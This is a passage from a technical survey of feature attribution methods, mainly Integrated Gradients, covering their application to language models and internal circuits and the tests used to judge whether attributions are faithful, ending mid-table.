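| Mask token | Training taught the model to treat it as missing text | Exists only in models trained to fill in blanks, such as BERT |
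| End-of-sequence token | Available in chat models | It has a meaning of its own, namely that the text is over |

The rule about matching features applies here too. If a prompt contains end-of-sequence markers, they score zero against an end-of-sequence baseline.

Whatever the baseline, the points in between are as unrealistic as they are for images. Halfway from "good" to padding lies a vector that belongs to no word. Sanyal and Ren therefore build a path that stays near real words:

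1. Among the current word's nearest neighbors in embedding space, pick one as an anchor.
2. Keep the anchor's dimensions that lie between the current word and the baseline. Reset the others to a value slightly closer to the baseline than the current word's. This gives the next point on the path.
3. Start again from the anchor, until the path has enough points.

The reset keeps the path monotone but moves its points off the real words again. The method beat IG in eight of the nine combinations of three BERT-type classifiers and three sets of film reviews. With DistilBERT on one dataset, deleting the top-scoring fifth of the words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.31, compared with 0.25 for IG.

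It's less clear that staying near similar words is the reason. In a variant for DistilBERT, they drew the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. On the IMDB reviews this variant still achieved about 90 percent of the improvement over IG in their log-odds test. More steps don't reduce the completeness gap either, because they make the path longer instead of sampling it more finely. Sanyal and Ren have to insert midpoints between its points. (*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the straight line first, then looks for real words near each.)

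*Sequential Integrated Gradients* addresses a different concern, that IG interpolates all the words of a sentence at once. The method instead moves one word at a time from the mask token's embedding to the word's own embedding, keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. But by completeness, the sum of a word's attributions over its embedding dimensions equals the change in output when the mask replaces the word. This sum is the word's occlusion score, which takes only two runs of the model and no integral to compute.

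### Which part of the answer to explain

A classifier makes one prediction, whereas a chat model makes one for every token it writes. An engineer can explain the log-probability of a single token yₜ, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. Or the target can be the whole answer, as in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025):

F = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 25,000 gradient evaluations to explain 500 output tokens one by one. Explaining their summed log-probability takes only 50, because a model given the finished answer computes all 500 log-probabilities in one forward pass.

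By linearity, attributing the log-probability of the whole answer at once gives exactly the sum of the 500 separate token attributions, but it doesn't show where in the answer a prompt word had its effect. If "cheap" in a prompt raises the log-probability of "affordable" by 2 and lowers that of "excellent" by 2, its score for the whole answer is 0. The effect on the one token that matters, such as a wrong "not", can also be hard to detect among the effects on hundreds of routine tokens. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) avoids the cancellation by computing scores token by token and adding their absolute values. "Cheap" then scores 4, but the score no longer shows whether the word raised or lowered the log-probabilities, and the method no longer satisfies completeness.

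As with classifiers, the advice for debugging is to find the token where the answer goes wrong and explain why the model scored it above a better one. This also takes only 50 gradient evaluations. The two tokens share the softmax denominator, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores before the softmax.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies real benchmark failures by attributing the difference between two tokens' scores to the input tokens, using a variant of LRP instead of IG. In one case, a user asked for an itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The difference explained was the comma's score minus the score of "and". The word "commas" in the instruction didn't count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did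 in the larger Qwen3-4B.

Few failures allow such a clean comparison. Tan and colleagues required that substituting the better token put the model back on a correct course, and between 17 and 41 percent of failures passed their filters, depending on the benchmark. For most of these failures in instruction following, coding and agent tasks, the annotators found what they judged to be the problem from the input scores alone. Many of the math failures stayed unexplained, even with scores for the inside of the network. These results depend on human judgment. The two annotators agreed on the type of outcome in only 47 to 71 percent of cases before they aligned their definitions. Afterwards, their agreement on coding failures rose to 88 percent.

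The first token of the prompt and other special markers often get very large scores regardless of the text. Attention heads tend to direct unneeded attention to them. Tan and colleagues leave these markers out when they scale the colors of a heat map, which makes the scores of the other words visible. This could also hide a relevant score, since in one math failure the opening marker supplied most of the support for the wrong token.

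### Tokens, phrases and sentences

Tokens are often too small to interpret. With IG, an engineer can add up the scores of the tokens in a word or sentence without rerunning the model, and the total is still that group's share of the change in output from the baseline. A long sentence can have a large total just because it has many tokens. With methods that remove text and rerun the model, the engineer has to choose the groups first, and that choice determines how many runs are needed and affects the resulting scores.

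*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users define the groups of text themselves, then runs KernelSHAP on those groups. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini declines to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Sentence-level scores identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that steak tartare is the only dish. After the user split off phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases scored high, and a fidelity measure based on removing and restoring text rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Four experts later compared earlier participants' groupings with those of two automatic methods and preferred the participants' groupings 64 percent of the time.

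This approach works through a commercial interface that returns only text, where IG is impossible because the user has no access to gradients. But it can require many calls, because CafGa requests ten answers for each combination of groups to estimate a probability. With 20 groups, the full setting allows up to 2,088 combinations, or 20,880 answers, although the interactive version uses fewer.

### IG against its rivals on current models

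Walker and Ewetz compared IG, using 20 steps, with several other methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their perturbation method replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the drop in the answer's log-probability. Context length probing makes the same replacement but measures the shift in the whole distribution over next tokens, and ReAGent replaces the sentence with text from another model.

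They used a deletion test and a coverage test. The deletion test removes prompt sentences from the highest score down and measures how fast the answer's probability falls. A faster fall gives a lower value, which is better. The coverage test inserts irrelevant sentences into math problems and counts how many of the original sentences receive a roughly equal share of the credit. Higher counts are better.

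| Method | Deletion, multi-step questions, Llama 3 8B | Deletion, math, Qwen 3 8B | Coverage, math, Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.474 | 0.204 | 0.582 |
| Attention times IG | 0.470 | 0.223 | 0.406 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.202 | 0.250 |
| Perturbation | 0.341 | 0.195 | 0.230 |

In the deletion test, context length probing beat IG in all eight main combinations of model and dataset, and perturbation beat IG in seven. This is expected, because the test deletes sentences in the same way as these methods do. In the coverage test, IG had the best score on three of the four models and almost the worst on the fourth, Llama 3 8B (0.160). Coverage assumes the model should use every original sentence about equally, which is plausible for short math problems but still a guess about the model. Multiplying by attention made little difference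 in the deletion test and lowered coverage on all four models.

Wang and Atanasova gave a model its five highest-scoring input words and asked it to revise its explanation of its own answer. Words chosen by attention worked best among several kinds of feedback, including words chosen by IG, and cut the share of unfaithful explanations from 55 to 36 percent. However, their test counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, so any hint that gets the model to list more input words may improve the result.

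LRP needed new rules to work on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. AttnLRP (2024) supplies them for attention layers. It takes one modified backward pass, and its scores don't add up exactly to the output. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested AttnLRP on transformers, some built on language models, that process gene activity in cells. LRP was the most faithful method for every architecture. IG came close in one comparison, with a faithfulness score of 1.160 against LRP's 1.283, but in another it scored −1.576, below a random ranking.

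Tan and colleagues took 60 language-model failures and masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with an older LRP variant and 3.7 with the plain gradient. They didn't test IG, so the result supports LRP over the plain gradient but doesn't show how IG compares. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-based scores for a token's influence on the whole predicted distribution or on the model's uncertainty. These scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

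The newest method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), combines ideas from IG and DeepLIFT. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked, then makes a single backward pass. Like DeepLIFT, it replaces gradients in that pass with ratios of output change to input change. When several inputs to an operation change together, as attention weights and values do, it splits their joint effect equally among them. The scores add up to the change in log-probability between the two runs. Like DeepLIFT's scores, they can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

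On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. Liang and colleagues also used tasks in which the model must follow a chain of variable assignments, so the relevant text is known. DeltaTrace's top tokens recovered 88 percent of that text, compared with 79 percent for AttnLRP and 30 percent for a perturbation method. The ranking again depends on the test, since the same perturbation method beat AttnLRP in deletion on 6 of the 13 tasks.

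*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out a bias in "soft" perturbation tests, which use each token's attribution score as the probability of keeping that token. A method with larger scores on average therefore keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone.

On present evidence, IG is not the obvious first choice for a language model, although it is for a small network. Replacing paragraphs one at a time is a simple way to find which paragraph of a long prompt mattered, and it works well. IG is more useful for dividing a particular difference in score among the words of a short passage, giving each word a positive or negative share.

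### When the answer depends on text the model wrote

Suppose a prompt says that there are three boxes with four apples each. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12". If we explain the final "12" while holding the written reasoning fixed, the prompt may get an attribution score near zero, even though the 3 and the 4 came from it, because the model can copy the "12" from its reasoning.

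Walker and Ewetz show that common methods for explaining generated text ignore this route. They keep each output token's scores for the prompt and throw away its scores for earlier output. Walker and Ewetz keep both, set negative scores to zero, and scale the scores for each output token so that they sum to 1. They then pass credit back through the intermediate text. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence is

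Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

which adds up the contributions of every route, direct or indirect. Here is a small case with two prompt sentences and one sentence of reasoning:

| | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares for the reasoning | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Shares for the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total for the answer | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 | |

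The two prompt sentences look equally important if we count only their direct influence. If we also pass the reasoning's share of the credit back to the prompt, the first sentence gets more than four times as much as the second.

This improved the deletion score in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11 percent for question answering and fact listing and 16 percent for math. With IG on Llama 3 8B, the score for multi-step questions fell from 0.474 to 0.412. But it also discards negative evidence. An instruction against commas would get no credit for correctly lowering the score of a comma, even though a missing negative score was what stood out in the Shakespeare example.

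*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) proposes FlashTrace, a method for the same problem that runs over 130 times faster than earlier ones. Even one pass of tracing importance back through the reasoning makes the scores more faithful. The gap is wider for agents, whose conversations can run to many turns. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each assistant turn back through its own context. With attention-based scores, this raised the share of true source turns found from 18 to 87 percent on TauBench, a benchmark of agent conversations.

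An engineer can instead explain the reasoning and the answer together, as Liang and colleagues do. The prompt then gets credit for making "3 × 4 = 12" likely. All of these methods hold the generated text fixed, so they can't show what the model would have written after a different prompt. Finding that out requires changing the prompt and generating again.

### IG inside the network

IG can also score internal components, such as neurons, or the connections between them. Let f be the activations of one layer, b their baseline and Fᵢ the function that computes component i of a later layer. The score of the connection from j to i is

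Aᵢⱼ = (fⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ (b + α(f − b)) dα

With the model's final output in place of Fᵢ, the same formula scores components instead of connections.

The alternative is to multiply fⱼ − bⱼ by a single gradient, but this brings back the saturation problem, for instance when an attention head puts 99 percent of its weight on one token. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares the two methods for finding circuits, which are small sets of connections that still perform a task when the rest of the network is disabled. Circuits chosen with IG preserved the model's performance better than those chosen with a single gradient.

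*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gives a theoretical argument for IG in this setting. Unlike pixels, which are natural units, the axes of a hidden layer are often arbitrary, and rotating them needn't change what the network computes. So the post adds an axiom to the usual ones: if we rotate the axes until the activation lies along one of them, that axis should get all the attribution.

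If the activation is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), a path that switches on one component at a time passes through (1, 0). That point is off the diagonal, so the path can give credit to a direction along which the activation is zero. The straight line avoids this by staying on the diagonal. The argument requires the path to stay the same when the axes rotate, because otherwise a method that drew a new monotone path along the new axes would also pass. It also relies on a form of Friedman's theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues later had to repair. The argument is weaker for neurons right after a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes those axes special.

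In the comments under the post, one reader objects more basically that there is no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, and doubts that completeness is worth having, since no sensible method can deliver it. Another commenter replies that scores without some bound of this kind hardly count as attributions. The objection is reasonable if the goal is to predict the effect of removing one component, because ablation measures that directly by setting the component to its baseline and rerunning the model. Completeness matters more when the goal is to divide a total among the components.

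Another exchange is about how much compute ablation and IG need. For a single connection, ablation needs less, because it takes one forward pass, while IG takes a forward and a backward pass per step. For all connections between two layers of d components each, commenters count d² ablations, compared with d times the number of steps for IG. With 1,000 components per layer and 50 steps, that is 1,000,000 ablations compared with 50,000 IG steps. The d² count applies when measuring each connection's separate effect on the model's final loss. Measuring only how the next layer reacts takes 1,000 ablations, because each one shows the change in all of that layer's components at once.

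Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose the baseline. Zero is awkward for functions such as the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at zero. The average activation is also awkward, because a layer's average output usually differs from its output at the average input, so scores don't add up from one layer to the next. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gets its baseline by running the model with the prompt masked and the generated tokens unchanged. The scores then add up to the effect of having the prompt, so at least their total has a clear meaning.

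Finding circuits also requires combining scores from many inputs. Scores of +2 and −2 would cancel in a plain average, as they can across baselines. Apollo Research squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 2 here. This keeps the strength of the connection but loses its sign, and the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

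## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Suppose a heat map for the class "husky" highlights the snow and not the dog. The network may rely on the snow, or the attribution method may have scored the wrong pixels. Painting over the snow may not show which, because the output can also change if the edited image is unlike those the network was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experiment that distinguished these three causes.

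Comparing the map with a human-drawn box around the object doesn't show whether the attribution reflects the model either. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted the leaf, which the network may well have used as evidence.

### Randomizing the network

One way to avoid altered pictures is to leave the picture alone and alter the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reason that if a heat map stays the same after random numbers replace everything the network learned, the map can't help anyone debug the network. They ran two versions of the test:

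- Weight randomization starts with a trained network. The tester replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the input, and computes a new heat map each time.
- Label randomization shuffles the labels of the training pictures. The tester trains a second network until it has memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, then compares its heat maps with those of the network trained on the real labels.

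Pairs of maps were compared by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, computed once with signs and once with absolute values. The other measures were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions.

Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed a lot, so these methods passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when every layer was randomized, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. An engineer who sees a crisp outline of a dog in such a map could easily mistake it for evidence that the network has found the dog.

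IG's result depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. With signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The same group had used only absolute values in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) explained IG's apparent similarity. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in every network, and two lists that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation whatever their other entries are. Even when only half the entries are shared zeros and the rest are random positive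 numbers, the correlation is above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of the absolute values dropped to about 0.4. It fell no further because IG multiplies the average gradient by the change in the pixel, so a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative score even if the gradient is random. Multiplying the same pictures by random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0.

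IG depends on what the network has learned, but a map of its absolute values can look convincing even for an untrained network. The sum of the scores fell toward zero as the network lost its training, and rescaling the colors for display hides this warning sign. Sundararajan and Taly said they hadn't shown IG to be trustworthy, only that the experiment hadn't shown it to be untrustworthy. They also agreed that the display matters because people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

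### Why a good method can fail and a bad one pass

A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so any reasonable map will highlight it, whether or not the network has learned anything. Similar maps from trained and untrained networks therefore needn't count against the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks in which the two networks should have different maps. In one, each input combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determines the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed on ordinary pictures, passed on this task, highlighting only the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in an untrained one.

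*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports problems with both the measurement and the randomization itself. SSIM is close to zero for two unrelated patches of noise, so a method that returned new random noise every time would pass with an excellent result. For the same reason, the test favors noisy methods such as the plain gradient.

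Randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to a pixel in the middle of a lake, no network built on top of them does either, and a correct map gives that pixel zero before and after the upper layers are randomized. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. In one such network, a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing a layer were still clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would be wrong.

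These objections help explain why Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and IG under randomization, but clearly beat them in a test that covered parts of the picture.

The test is still worth running to reject methods, but not to rank them. It takes a few minutes on one's own network. An engineer should randomize all the layers, confirm that the outputs have changed, and keep the signs when comparing the maps. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging, but they worry that so many methods pass a carefully designed version of the test that passing is weak evidence in a method's favor.

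### Deletion and insertion curves

Once a map clearly depends on the network, the next step is to check whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularized two tests for this. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, as it did with the sentences of a prompt, and a smaller area under the probability curve indicates a better map. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

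For example, take a toy dog detector with four image patches, each worth 1 if visible and 0 if covered:

F = 0.7 × min(1, left ear + right ear) + 0.3 × tail

The fourth patch is grass, which has no effect. One visible ear is enough to give the full 0.7. If the baseline is the image with every patch covered, IG gives each ear 0.35, the tail 0.3 and the grass 0. Ranking A follows these scores: left ear, right ear, tail, grass. Ranking B is left ear, tail, grass, right ear.

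| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, ranking A | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Deletion, ranking B | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, ranking A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, ranking B | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The deletion and insertion tests can favor different rankings of the same picture's features, even on the same network. Suppose a network can recognize a dog from either ear, and the tail adds further evidence. The deletion test removes features in ranked order and measures how quickly the dog score falls. Ranking A wins this test because it puts both ears first, and both must be removed to destroy the evidence. The insertion test adds features in ranked order and measures how quickly the score rises. Since one ear is enough, the tail should come next, so the winner is ranking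 B, which does this even though it places the second ear below the grass.

Curves with different shapes can also have the same area, so it's better to look at the curve itself. *RISE* includes a picture of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, which *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets as meaning that about 27 percent of the pixels must be removed before the network completely stops recognizing the albatross. This is right if the probability stays near 1 and then drops suddenly to 0, but a gradual decline can have the same area.

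Tests that remove pixels also require a choice of what to replace them with. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region on a plain grey canvas may produce something the network classifies as a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant color, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, points out that the results also depend on the size of the removed regions and on whether the curve tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

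### Removing pixels and retraining

The drop in accuracy can come from lost information or from the altered pictures being unfamiliar to the network. To separate the two, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed 90 percent of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a normal network fell from 77 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on pictures with 90 percent of the pixels missing reached 64 percent. Most of the information was therefore still there, and most of the first network's drop came from the pictures being unfamiliar.

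Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore works like this:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower it is, the better the attribution.

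"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested the effect of retraining a model after removing features on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The test used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the useless ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75 percent of the features were gone and only the four informative ones were left to remove.

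IG did badly on photographs. The table shows percent accuracy after removing 90 percent of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared computes IG on 15 noisy copies of the picture and averages the squared attributions.

| Dataset | Nothing removed | Random pixels | IG | SmoothGrad-Squared with IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.7 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 66.7 | 38.1 | 60.3 | 14.9 |
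| Food-101 (dishes) | 84.5 | 68.4 | 80.9 | 27.8 |

Removing the pixels that IG ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random, and the same was true for the gradient and Guided Backpropagation. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on small photographs, where accuracy with IG's ranking didn't drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed.

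The signs of the scores probably also explain part of this result. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so pixels with strongly negative scores stayed in longest, and a new network could learn from them. Squaring the scores before ranking made IG slightly better than random. Keeping the signs helps IG in the randomization test but hurts it here, so a report on either test needs to state how signs were treated.

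### What retraining changes

ROAR tests a different network from the one the engineer wants to understand. It measures whether the removed pixels contained information about the label that the remaining pixels lack, but the original network may have used only some of the available information.

ROAR can give a poor score to an attribution that would be useful for debugging. For the arthritis network that relies on a hospital's tag, a perfect attribution highlights the tag. ROAR removes the tag from every X-ray and trains a new network, which learns to diagnose from the joint instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the perfect attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network has changed and that redundant features can hide a good ranking. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once all copies of the information are gone, so they test removing several different percentages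 of the features.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, which ROAR then replaces with a patch of plain color. The new network can learn the label from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a poor score.

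Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each gap with a slightly noisy blend of the neighboring pixels, which makes the gap's shape hard to detect. It skips the retraining, saving up to 99 percent of the computation. It also made the ranking of methods more consistent whether the most important or the least important pixels were removed first. But *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that ROAD's rankings still varied between datasets and networks, so the top method on a published benchmark may not be the best one for one's own model.

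Both tests also favor blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90 percent of the area of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as a single random rectangle, without using the network to choose what to remove. The retrained network reached 62 percent accuracy with the scattered pixels removed but only 5 percent with the rectangle removed, because scattered gaps are easier to fill in from their surroundings than one large hole.

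They then blurred the heat maps of various methods before running the tests. The blur has no access to the network, so it can't add information about it. Yet blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. Before blurring, the roughness of the removed regions alone accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in accuracy among methods.

This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, which tended to remove whole objects. But it doesn't explain why IG did worse than randomly chosen pixels, which are at least as scattered as IG's.

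### Tasks with a known answer

None of these tests checks an attribution against a known correct answer. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), most metrics only show how a method compares with other methods, because nobody knows the correct attribution. Researchers can solve this by building a task or model whose relevant features are known in advance. *XAI-Units* provides a collection of such cases as unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for ordinary code.

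Yona and Greenfeld tested attribution methods on pictures of handwritten digits. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99 percent accuracy, which is possible only if each network uses the right object. In the examples they show, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. An edge detector would have highlighted both objects in both cases.

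An engineer can run the same check on the kind of data and network she actually uses. It has limits, however. High accuracy guarantees that the network uses the rectangle, but it may use only one corner, and a map that covers the whole rectangle would then be partly wrong. Knowing which features matter also doesn't determine how to share the credit between redundant ones, such as the dog's two ears. (Experiments that plant a fault in a realistic model use the same idea to test whether attributions reveal it.)

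### Stability

If two pictures look identical and the network gives both the same output, most people expect similar heat maps. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures this with maximum sensitivity, which is the largest change in the attribution A when the input x moves by at most a small distance r:

max ‖A(z) − A(x)‖, over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ r

In practice, one tries a sample of nearby inputs and takes the worst result. For example, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses 20 random changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations. Because a sample can miss the worst case, the estimate is a lower bound on it.

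A useless method can easily achieve a low instability value. A map that never changes is perfectly stable, and an edge detector comes close. Fresh random noise passes the weight randomization test but fails the stability test, so the two are more useful together. Instability doesn't always mean the method is flawed. For example, IG's attributions for min(x₁, x₂) jump suddenly, but the jump correctly reflects which feature limits the output.

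People can also build a model so that its attributions mislead while its predictions hardly change, as Sarpong and Commey note. These tests are therefore weaker evidence when the model comes from an untrusted source.

### Do the tests agree with each other?

Only some faithfulness metrics agree on how to rank explanation methods. *DocXEval* (2026) compared the rankings from several metrics for models that interpret documents. Five metrics, all based on removing parts of the input, agreed strongly with each other. Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the others. These two also failed to separate the methods reliably, so random error may explain some of the disagreement.

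The September 2026 study that estimated stability from 20 changes proposes another metric, which builds a simple predictor from the attributions and measures how well that predictor reproduces the model's outputs. For a given dataset and model, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.45 with a removal-based metric and 0.43 with infidelity. These correlations are only moderate, so one metric couldn't replace another.

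More data won't remove all of the disagreement, because some metrics measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that simply name the important features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the named features remain, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, and higher is better.

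In the dog detector, suppose one explanation names the left ear and another names the tail:

| Explanation | Output with only this patch | Sufficiency | Output without this patch | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left ear | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tail | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The left ear scores higher on sufficiency, and the tail scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. The left ear alone supports the prediction more strongly than the tail alone does, but removing the ear lowers the detector's score less because the detector can still use the other ear.

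The third metric, infidelity, treats the scores as predictions. For each change to the input, it adds up the scores of the removed patches, subtracts the actual drop in output, and squares the result. If we remove only the left ear, IG's score predicts a drop of 0.35. The actual drop is 0, so the squared error is about 0.12. Occlusion gives the ear a score of 0 and has no error. If we remove both ears, IG correctly predicts a drop of 0.7, while occlusion predicts 0 and has a squared error of 0.49. So which method looks more faithful depends on which patches we remove together.

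Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness requirement is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. They think the purpose of the explanation should guide these choices, and they apply this idea to the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse. This setting justified some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but left others open.

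The same approach works for debugging. An engineer who plans to crop a tag out of every X-ray should care most about comprehensiveness, which measures how the model's output changes when the tag is removed. If she fears that the tag alone can trigger a diagnosis, sufficiency is more relevant. She should choose the metric before seeing the results so that they don't influence her choice.

### If a method passes everything

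Suppose IG passes all of these tests on the engineer's own network. Its signed maps change completely when the weights are randomized, its deletion and insertion curves are better than those for a random order with several replacement colors, it finds the right object in a synthetic task, and its maps are stable. If a map then highlights the snow around a husky, a flaw in the attribution method is no longer the most likely explanation, and she has good reason to investigate the network.

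Even if an attribution method passes these tests, a developer can't be certain that a particular map is accurate, because the test results are averages over many images. Nor can she conclude that the network is sound because its maps look normal. The tests don't take into account what the network should rely on, so a method can pass them all on a network that diagnoses arthritis from a hospital's tag in the image.

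## What a score does and does not imply about the model's behaviour

Even when a score is accurate, a positive value does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. People often draw both conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu, Rizzo and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

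### Misleading signs and zeros

Even in the lender's linear model, a feature can have a positive score when raising it would lower the risk score. Income has a coefficient of −0.02, so an income of $50,000, which is below the average applicant's, scored +0.2 against that baseline. Dividing the score by the income's difference from the baseline recovers the coefficient.

In a nonlinear model, no such correction works. Take two models with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

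- f(x) = x
- g rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling.

Models f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1 in both. For g, this score is the average of a slope of 4 over the first half of the straight line from baseline to input and a slope of −2 over the second half. Although the scores are equal, raising x slightly above 1 increases the output of f and decreases that of g.

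A score of zero can be misleading in the same way. Suppose h rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 0 at x = 1. The score for x is 0, as it would be if the model always output 0.

| Model | Score of x | Slope at the input | Output at x = 0.9 | Output at x = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| g | 1 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| h | 0 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

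All four scores are correct as accounts of the difference between baseline and input. They just don't determine what happens near the input.

With more than one feature, a Shapley value can point to the wrong feature altogether. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a family of small examples, of which this is one:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
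| --- | --- | --- |
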